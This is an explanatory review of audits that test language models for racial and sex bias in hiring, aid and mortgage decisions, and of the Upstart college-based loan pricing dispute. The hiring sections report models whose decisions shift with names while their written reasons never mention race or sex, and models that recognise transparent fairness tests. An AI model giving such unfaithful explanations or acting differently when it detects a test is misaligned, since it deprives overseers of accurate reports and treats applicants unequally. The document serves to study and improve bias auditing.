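In June 2026, Gao and colleagues published an audit of fourteen models from eight companies, released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They gave each model the employer, job title, location and date, followed by one candidate's profile, and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. They set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

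In the table, a positive gap favours white names and a negative gap favours Black names:

| Model | Yes to the white name only | Yes to the Black name only | Net gap (points) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | 3.7% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
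| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | 9.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | 8.1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |
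| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the audit from 2023 and the only one that favoured white names. Its gap is about the same size as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. Because it approved 91% of candidates, that gap meant it turned down Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than white-named ones. All thirteen later models leaned towards Black names, and for seven of them the gap remained significant after a correction for running fourteen tests. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex differences favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

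Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations. They suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of models first pushed the models past neutral and then brought them back towards it. The gaps for OpenAI's small commercial models fit this explanation, moving from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, and a single model from 2023 is weak evidence about a generation. Size may also matter, since Meta released both Llama models in 2024 and the smaller one has by far the larger gap.

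Most of the changes also cancel out in the net gap. GPT-oss-120b has a gap of only 0.16 points, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs. It approved only 13% of candidates overall, so those pairs make up about six in ten of the pairs in which it approved anyone.

However, these counts aren't clean causal discrimination scores. Gao and colleagues report no comparison between two white names or two Black names, so some answers might have changed with any new name. A few might have changed if the tester had run the same résumé again, because a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. There is also an unexplained difference in GPT-oss-120b's approval rate, which was 13% in the race comparison and 45% in the sex comparison, although both used the same advertisements and instructions.

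### Earlier audits in both directions

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model from the researchers' own company, Anthropic. The researchers had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as job offers, mortgages, parole and organ transplants. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 questions. For each combination, they measured how far the log-odds of a yes, log(p/(1 − p)), differed from the log-odds for a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1 means that if he had a 50% chance of a yes, the other person would have a 73% chance.

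Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race were smaller when a name suggested it than when the question stated it, and the effect for Black names was no longer significant. Tamkin and colleagues removed most of the bias by adding a sentence or two to the question. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore demographic details, cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance of a favourable decision to 54%. The new decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

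Embedding models produced the opposite result. These models turn documents into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested them in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. According to a University of Washington press release (2024), they used models from three companies and 120 first names associated with white and Black men and women. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) report that some of the systems discriminated significantly by race and sex, especially against Black men.

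In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. They first had GPT-3.5 rate the actual applicants from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants got the top rating more often than white applicants, but white applicants were more likely to get at least a 4. An employer's choice of cutoff could therefore change which group appeared ahead. Either gap might also have reflected real differences in qualifications.

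To separate these explanations, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities chosen at random. Eight models rated the applications. They generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones. The pattern for GPT-3.5 persisted when the researchers moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia, and when they told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination.

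These results don't fit a simple reversal after 2023. Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, favoured non-white people, and GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants in the Texas audit but white applicants in Gao and colleagues' audit. (The two audits may have used different versions of GPT-3.5.) *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists four other audits from 2024 and 2025 that found bias against women or minorities. It also cites an audit in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women's names when choosing from a set of candidates, but proposed lower salaries for women when assessing candidates one at a time.

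### Adding a real employer

Tamkin and colleagues' success with a short instruction did not extend to more realistic hiring tasks. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT résumés and instructions to avoid bias. With little other context, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates.

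Adding the same details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking for an explanation before each answer removed the gaps, but they returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, Karvonen and Marks had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone, with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed phrases from Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which had seemed a likely cause.

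Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, and gave ordinary professional reasons for both decisions. An employer who reviews only the explanations would therefore miss a bias that a swap test easily detects.

Their remedy changes the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers v. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference as a direction u, scaled to length 1. They did the same for men and women. While the model reads a résumé, they replace each v with

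v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is halfway between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages are 1 and 3, for example, every candidate gets the value 2 in that direction, whatever the name on the résumé. The rest of v stays the same.

On four models whose internal numbers are public, this change reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually to below 1. It also worked when the cue was a college instead of a name. Two of the models lost less than half a point on a standard test of general knowledge, but the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. An employer that uses a closed model can't make this change. A remaining gap of 2.5 points would be larger than all but one of the gaps in Gao and colleagues' table.

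### Rating people one at a time or side by side

Lukk thinks many of the contradictions come from the format of the audit. He wrote 75 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, and made 600 versions by changing the name on each to suggest one of four racial groups and either sex. Fourteen models rated requests from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among them.

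When the models rated one request at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, and gave Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly smaller advantages. When the models ranked requests, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below white claimants. They placed Hispanic claimants 0.044 positions below, a difference that was not quite significant, and showed no clear difference for Black claimants. All these effects are tiny, but the same models could look biased for Asian people when rating and against them when ranking.

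How the models divided money depended on how obvious the test was. In a transparent version, the requests were identical except for the names, and the typical model gave everyone an equal share every time. In a disguised version, the people also had different problems, and the typical model divided the money equally only 2% of the time when race varied. The average racial gap was $36 in the transparent version and $121 in the disguised one.

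Some of that increase may be noise. Lukk averages the size of each model's gap and ignores its direction, so random differences raise the average. These differences are bound to be larger when the requests differ in content than when the models split the money equally. The disguised gaps were also small compared with the effects of how people explained their need. Claimants who blamed a stigmatized cause such as drinking received $795 more if they said they were getting treatment.

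### A repeat in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, consumer lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In each field, they combined twelve applications with 40 names, ten for each of four racial groups. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

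They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's, for each combination of three fields and three formats. None of the 36 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

A few differences came close to passing the correction for multiple comparisons. Black-named applicants got ratings 0.047 points higher in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, about half of Lukk's 0.09, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The interval for lending implies a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003, but the smallest of the 36 p-values must be below about 0.0014 to pass on its own. These results seem to be weak evidence of a small advantage in ratings. In triage, the difference was only 0.003 points.

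For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. The five models together made 600 decisions for each race, so the gap amounts to about one decision. The narrow interval suggests that names hardly ever changed an answer, possibly because few of the twelve applications were borderline. Gao and colleagues used thousands of advertisements and profiles, which must have included many more close calls, and their models gave different answers for 2% to 15% of pairs.

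### What the null result excludes

A non-significant result can simply mean that an experiment was too small. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them:

| Disparity added | Disparity recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
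| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The method clearly detects disparities of 0.25 or more. Its estimates of smaller disparities are roughly right on average, but their intervals include zero. The effects Lukk reported are in this smaller range.

Equivalence tests give stronger evidence that an effect is small. An ordinary test checks whether the data rule out zero effect, while an equivalence test checks whether they rule out an effect as large as a margin chosen in advance. The test passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside that margin. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at the effect sizes Lukk had found, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking positions. In hiring, the interval for ratings extended to 0.084 points, just inside the margin.

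The original hiring rankings were too imprecise to show that the gap between Black and white names was within the margin of 0.067 positions, so the researchers added 600 more groups of four after seeing the first results. They disclose this and report the extra data separately from the planned tests. With all the data, the gap was 0.008 positions, and the interval extended to 0.052, which is inside the margin.

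Lukk found a 0.067-position penalty for Asian names and no clear effect for Black names. The equivalence test compares Black names with white ones, so it doesn't rule out the penalty for Asian names. In lending and triage, the rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a penalty of 0.067 could have gone unnoticed there for any group.

The models could also rank people equally, which Vohra and Ravikiran say earlier side-by-side audits did not allow. Some of the published penalties may have arisen because those audits forced a model to order people it would otherwise have ranked equally. When the researchers gave their five models Lukk's original aid requests, both effects had the same direction as in his results, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something in the aid requests, though the replication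 is too imprecise to establish that.

### List order and models that identify the test

Applicants listed first gained 0.11 ranking positions in the disguised groups. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so being listed first mattered about as much as any demographic difference and perhaps more. Vohra and Ravikiran could separate the effect of order from that of race because each race appeared equally often in each place in the list and at each level of quality. In an audit that always listed the white candidate first, the effect of order could easily look like racial bias.

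The researchers also showed each model its earlier request and asked what it had been for. In their own words, the models described 89% of the transparent groups as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised groups and none of the applications they had judged one at a time.

The numbers were very different with multiple-choice answers. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of the options, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised groups. But they also chose it for 74% of similar groups in which every name came from the same race and sex. The option itself probably suggested the answer. (The rate from free answers has a weakness too, because the researchers scored them with a list of keywords that they had not validated.)

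Every model ranked all four candidates equally in every transparent group, much as Lukk's models had split the money equally. This may mean only that the applications were equally good, not that models hide their preferences when they identify a test. Vohra and Ravikiran also included groups in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models ranked those applications equally every time too, and they described 89% of these groups as fairness tests.

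This weakens one of Lukk's arguments. He thought equal splitting was specific to protected attributes because models rarely split the money equally when people gave different reasons for needing help. But those reasons affect how deserving someone seems, while a hobby doesn't affect whether someone can do a job. Either way, an employer can learn little from a transparent comparison about how a model ranks the varied candidates in a real pool.

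### Rare changes that averages miss

Employers also use language models to summarize résumés for a recruiter or another model to read. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, generated 982,656 summaries with four models to test whether names affect them. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Three sentences of each summary had to report facts from the résumé, and a fourth had to explain how well the applicant suited the job. Each model summarized every version twice with different random seeds, so the researchers could compare the effect of changing the name with the ordinary variation between runs.

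Across the eight groups, the summaries' average length differed by less than one word, and their average sentiment by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The exceptions were in the summaries' fourth sentence. In one summary for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote that an applicant with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff". When the same résumé carried a Black man's name, Llama wrote that it showed "staff management". A classifier that measures how strongly a text presents someone as taking charge scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90.

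To see whether such wording affects decisions, Nghiem and colleagues had two models score applicants from 1 to 10 for their fit with the job. If k of the eight names reach the passing score, then k(8 − k) of the 28 possible pairs of names get different decisions. When six names pass, for example, 12 of the 28 pairs differ, or 43%. With a passing score of 6, and summaries written by Gemma, the average shares were:

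| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the fourth sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumés directly, they consistently scored some racial groups higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence, it showed no significant difference between groups, so it would have passed an audit of average scores. But its scores for the same applicant differed by at least two points between names in 14% of cases, up from 5.4% when it read the résumé. In Gao and colleagues' terms, the net gap disappeared, but more decisions changed.

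The table gives less reason for concern about full summaries. Decisions differed slightly less often with them than with the résumé for one judge, and slightly more often for the other. The problem was worse in the tenth of cases where the fourth sentence varied most in how strongly it presented the applicant as taking charge. In those cases, 15.2% of applicants had scores at least two points apart with the full summary, compared with 7.2% with the résumé.

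Names may not be the main cause of these rare changes. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name greatly altered the fourth sentence, a new random seed did too. As an inexpensive safeguard, an employer could run each résumé twice under the applicant's own name and have a person review any with very different results. That would catch roughly three-quarters of the risky cases without recording applicants' race.

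### Background without a name

Removing names guarantees that a model passes a name-swap test, but other details can still suggest an applicant's race or sex. When Gaebler and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the teaching applications, the gaps between the actual groups hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what remained.

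Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added one line giving membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. A college can also suggest prestige or a field of study, but the gap shrank greatly under Karvonen and Marks's change to the models, which they had derived from texts about race. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race.

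Employers can delete colleges and languages from a résumé because each has its own field. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested whether ordinary sentences about interests and community work also reveal a candidate's background. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions differed only in the additional information section, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or no particular background. Every version listed English as the only language.

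Nine models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average, even though they were allowed to answer that they couldn't tell. Every model was always right when the clues were explicit, but success rates ranged from 8.6% to 69% across models when the clues were subtlest. Results on real résumés should fall somewhere in that range, depending on the model and on what applicants write about themselves.

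Identifying an applicant's background had almost no effect on the hiring scores. Any difference shared by the minority groups was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. This is reassuring, but the test was easy to pass because every résumé met the job's mandatory requirements and most of the models shortlisted everybody, which left little room for background to affect the result.

Chen and Xiao also show how an audit can create a disparity. In one version of their test, models compared résumés with and without the additional section and had to pick a winner. The selection rate for minority backgrounds appeared to be 0.39 times the rate for Anglo ones, far below the 0.8 at which US regulators become concerned. But the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models judged at least 94% of the comparisons to be ties, and the disparity disappeared.

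### Designing an audit that can be trusted

An audit needs to use the employer's own instructions, company details and cutoff, because Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points that a simpler test had missed. It also needs plenty of borderline candidates, since a name is unlikely to change the decision on someone who is clearly qualified or clearly not. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, also include unqualified candidates in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), so their audit can detect a model that wrongly promotes people as well as one that wrongly demotes them. If a language model writes the test résumés, they recommend scoring them with another company's model, in case a model gives higher scores to its own style.

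The number of pairs matters more than many small audits have allowed for. If a share s of n pairs get different answers, and the changes roughly balance, the margin of error on the net gap is about

1.96√(s/n).

If the model's output changes in 6% of pairs, testing 100 pairs gives a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points, too wide to detect any of the gaps in Gao and colleagues' table. Reducing the margin to half a point takes about 9,200 pairs. A tester who wants to report that a model is fair should also choose the largest acceptable gap in advance, then show that the data rule out anything larger.

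Changed decisions also need a baseline. The tester can run the same résumé twice and can swap two names from the same group, then subtract how often the decision changes in those tests from how often it changes between names of different races. Adding a version without a name can reveal a penalty that applies to every named version, which comparing the named versions only with one another might not show. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that one model, Gemini-fast, gave an underqualified candidate lower scores under Black, Hispanic and white names alike.

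Each name also has to appear with the same mix of applications. Vohra and Ravikiran got this wrong in a side experiment on the wording of their instructions. Under one new wording, Black-named applicants seemed to score 0.42 points lower than white-named ones, but the schedule had given them weaker applications. The researchers found the error by checking the ratings under the original wording, which averaged 2.96 for Black-named applicants and 3.39 for white-named ones. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the wording almost disappeared.

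An audit of a ranking system should report more than one measure. Yashwant and colleagues applied nine measures to 100 candidates and ten versions of their résumés, including a neutral version with no demographic signal. Changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within their limits for every version, but one measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking and one measure of ranking quality produced borderline warnings. One of those warnings was for the neutral version.

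## Loan pricing and mortgage decisions tested with matched applications

US lenders generally can't use race to decide who gets a loan or at what price, so an outsider testing a lender for racial bias usually has no race field to change. One audit dealt with this by requesting quotes from the lender Upstart and changing the applicant's college. Another gave real mortgage applications to language models and added the applicant's race.

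### One borrower and several colleges

Upstart is an online platform whose model uses education and employment, as well as credit history, to price consumer loans. For the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020), the center, a nonprofit, invented a 24-year-old New Yorker with a bachelor's degree. He earned $50,000 a year as an analyst, had $5,000 in savings and had been in his job for five months. The center asked Upstart's website for quotes on a $30,000 loan to refinance his student debt, and changed only where he had studied. These are the quotes for a five-year loan:

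| College | Annual percentage rate | Origination fee | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University (NYU) | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State University | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard University | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

Howard is a historically Black university and New Mexico State is a Hispanic-serving one. The center puts the extra cost for the Howard graduate at $3,499, though the totals in the table differ by $3,497. The fee comes out of the $30,000, so he also has $729 less to put towards his old loans. Together with the $3,497 in extra repayments, this makes him $4,226 worse off.

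According to Bloomberg's *Lender Disputes Accusations of Discrimination Based on College*, Upstart said that the center had cherry-picked its examples. It also said that one person had applied 26 times over two and a half months, while both that person's creditworthiness and Upstart's model changed materially. The second objection is reasonable because Upstart checks each applicant's credit report, and the center could keep the answers on the form the same but not the credit file. Requesting the quotes in random order, and repeating the NYU quote at the end, would have separated the effect of the college from these changes.

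Still, five percentage points is a large gap for such changes to explain, and the center reports consistent results for other colleges. At the time, Upstart's model also grouped colleges by their incoming students' average SAT and ACT scores, so the college could have affected the price.

Upstart's co-founder Gu replied in *Upstart's Commitment to Fair Lending* that quarterly tests on millions of real applicants consistently showed less bias when the model used data such as education and occupation. Both this and the center's result can be true, because a model could treat Black applicants better than one based on credit scores alone and still charge a Howard graduate more than an otherwise identical NYU graduate.

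### What changing the college can show

About 89% of Howard's students are Black, so a higher price for its graduates falls mostly on Black borrowers. But the college is a proxy for race, and the center never changed the applicant's race itself. If the model uses only the college, Black and white graduates of the same college get the same quote, which is higher for Howard than for NYU.

The test also can't show which feature of Howard raised the price. Senator Warren's office presumed the cause was Howard's lower average test scores. Adding mostly white colleges with similar scores would have tested this. If their graduates had received the same quotes as Howard graduates, the model would not have been responding to the college's racial make-up itself, though it could still have disadvantaged Black borrowers as a group.

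The $3,497 penalty applies only to borrowers from certain colleges, so it is not the average gap between Upstart's Black and white customers. If 10% of Black borrowers and no white borrowers had attended those colleges, the penalty would add about $350 to that gap, and other inputs could add to or offset this amount.

The center's other case study is weaker. It found that a community college student would pay Wells Fargo $1,134 more on a $10,000 loan than a student at a four-year college. But the bank offered the two students different products, with terms of 12 and 15 years, and the center used the average of the advertised rates. At the highest advertised rates, the student at the four-year college would pay slightly more in total ($24,335 against $24,200).

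### Tests from inside Upstart

In December 2020, Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as independent monitor. In the last of its four public reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the firm takes no position on the 2020 test. The firm's own tests could not have confirmed or refuted its result, because Upstart changed how it used education data before they began.

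Upstart began grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes instead of by test scores. It also adjusted the incomes for minority-serving colleges so that their average matched that of other colleges. If a minority-serving college's graduates earn 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above average overall. The adjustment should help Howard's graduates but not New Mexico State's, because Upstart applied it only where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group, and New Mexico State is about 59% Hispanic.

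Upstart's model has no race input, so the monitor, Relman Colfax, looked for close proxies, meaning inputs whose predictive value comes solely or largely from their correlation with a protected attribute. It trained simpler models to predict applicants' race from Upstart's inputs and measured their success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and mistaken labels. Guessing from each group's share of the data scored 0.434. The best model using Upstart's inputs scored only 0.495, and no single input stood out as a predictor of race.

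If one had, the monitor planned to retrain Upstart's model separately on white and non-white applicants, with and without that input. An input that helps the model only by revealing who is white would not help when the applicants are all white or all non-white.

The monitor therefore found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race. However, a test of average accuracy can miss an input that reveals the race of only a few people. For example, attending Howard is strong evidence about someone's race, but few applicants went there, so it would hardly change the overall score. Relman Colfax also warns that the model can combine inputs in ways the test didn't examine.

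The monitor then divided each protected group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to investigate. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and still below it in early 2022. No other group tested had a ratio that low. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, but those gaps stayed under the monitor's threshold.

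Prices and approvals are linked because Upstart refuses anyone whose calculated rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. A lender with a lower maximum will therefore tend to show a larger approval gap and a smaller price gap.

Upstart told National Mortgage News, in *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, that approval gaps for Black applicants were an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores. This may well explain the gap, but it doesn't show that a lender has to accept it.

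### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't record race, so the monitor had to use estimates. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines how common a surname is in each group with where the members of each group live. For race r, surname s and area g,

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r).

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and an area is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying each race's share of the surname by the fraction of that race living in the area gives a ratio of 3 to 1, so someone with that surname in that area has a 75% chance of being Black. This calculation assumes that among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where they live.

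Relman Colfax then used the probabilities as weights, so an applicant with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group.

Even when every probability is right, this can hide much of a gap. Imagine two areas with 500 applicants each, one 80% Black and 20% white and the other the reverse. Surnames give no further information, and the lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants in both areas:

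| Measure | Black applicants | White applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True approval rate | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Rate estimated with weights | 66.4% | 73.6% | 0.90 |

The weights count 80% of each white applicant in the mostly Black area toward the Black group, which brings the two estimated rates closer together. The estimated ratio is 0.902, so an auditor using the monitor's threshold would not investigate.

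The weighted rates are reliable if Black and white applicants with the same surname and area have the same chance of approval. The method understates the gap if the Black applicants are approved less often than the white applicants they share a surname and area with, and overstates it if they are approved more often. The probabilities can also be wrong, for example if the people who apply to an online lender differ from their neighbours.

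Some auditors instead assign people to a group only when the probability passes a cutoff, such as 80%. This leaves out many people in mixed areas, whose experience may differ. In the example, this method gives a ratio of 0.84, which is closer to the true ratio but still too high.

The estimates of race were too unreliable for the monitor to test outcomes for American Indian, Alaska Native or multiracial applicants. Errors in the estimates also weaken the search for proxies, because even an input that revealed race perfectly would not match the incorrect estimates.

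### The dispute over a less discriminatory model

Having found an approval gap, the monitor looked for versions of the model that would narrow it. It tried many combinations of inputs and retuned the model for each. The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), concentrates on two alternatives:

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
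|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | higher | higher, and at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Lenders' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at predicting who would default. Its extra error presumably came mostly from predicting who would repay early. Early repayment also matters to lenders because they lose interest. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had already updated its model.

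Relman Colfax and Upstart disagreed about how much accuracy Upstart should give up. Relman Colfax estimated the range in which the existing model's error was likely to fall, and would accept an alternative model whose error was within that range, up to 10 points worse. Upstart measured the difference between the two models directly.

These methods can give opposite answers. Suppose the existing model has an error of 100, give or take 10, and the alternative has an error of 105. Both models are tested on the same borrowers, so the difference between their errors might be 5, give or take 1. The monitor would accept the alternative because 105 is within 10 of 100, while Upstart would reject it because it is reliably worse.

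Upstart's method is better for testing whether one model is less accurate than another, but it doesn't show whether the lost accuracy matters in practice. The monitor offered some evidence that it might not. In one experiment, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on borrowers from the same years as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on borrowers from early 2019. The experiment used a simplified model, though, and some information from the later period had influenced the choice of inputs. The monitor's range is also an odd limit on business losses, because a noisier measure of accuracy would allow a worse model.

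The monitor argues most persuasively that developers tune the existing model to minimize this error, so alternatives will often score slightly worse, and a lender that insists on equal accuracy may almost never adopt one. Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations, but it and the monitor had not agreed on this one when the monitorship ended in March 2024. The July 2026 change to federal credit rules gave lenders outside housing less legal reason to look for such models.

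### Mortgage applications with race added

Mortgage lenders report applicants' race to the federal government, although they are not allowed to use it in their decisions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real applications from the 2022 records and wrote six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They added the scores because the public records omit them. Income, debts, loan amount, property value and state stayed the same across versions. In April 2024 they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and which interest rate to offer, from 3% to 10% in half-point steps.

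On average, the model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white ones and offered them rates 0.35 points higher. The effect on approvals was as large as lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points. The effect on rates was equivalent to about 30 points. Both gaps narrowed as credit scores rose. The fitted equations imply these differences:

| Credit score | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
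|---|---|---|
| 640 | 14.4 points | 0.49 points |
| 715 | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| 790 | 2.6 points | 0.21 points |

At a score of 654, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years on a $334,000 loan. The gaps were also wider for applicants with more debt relative to their income and for loans large relative to the property's value.

These are net gaps, and GPT-4 Turbo could change a rate only in half-point steps. If every change had been one step up for the Black applicant, an average gap of 0.35 points would mean that 70% of the applications got a different rate. The share would be lower if some changes were larger than one step, and higher if some Black applicants got lower rates.

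All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, offered Black applicants higher interest rates. Approvals varied more, partly because Meta's two models approved almost everyone. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74% of the applications that described the applicant as Black, compared with nearly all of the others. A lender that sent the unanswered applications to its staff would still treat Black applicants differently.

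To check whether a higher risk of missed payments could justify charging Black borrowers higher rates, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved loans to records of real credit scores and later repayments. When GPT-4 Turbo wasn't given the borrower's race, its rates for Black and white borrowers hardly differed after adjusting for credit score, debts and loan size relative to property value. Including race produced an adjusted gap of 0.43 points, according to slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), also titled *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*.

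They found no significant difference in late payments and concluded that the model's use of race was unlikely to maximize profit. But the estimate was imprecise. Black borrowers were 1.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind, with a 95% interval of roughly −7 to +9 points, which is wide given that fewer than 10% of all borrowers fell behind. The data also covered only applicants whom lenders had approved.

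### Names, cities and an instruction to avoid bias

A bank is more likely to give a language model an applicant's name and address than a line stating the applicant's race. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the race line with a name, applicants with distinctively Black names had an approval rate 1.3 percentage points lower and an interest rate 0.10 percentage points higher. The gaps were three to seven times larger when the prompt stated race.

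They also compared the cities with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents in each state. The model offered rates 0.06 points higher in the cities with the highest shares, but approvals did not differ significantly. A city, like a college, can affect a loan for reasons other than race, such as its housing market.

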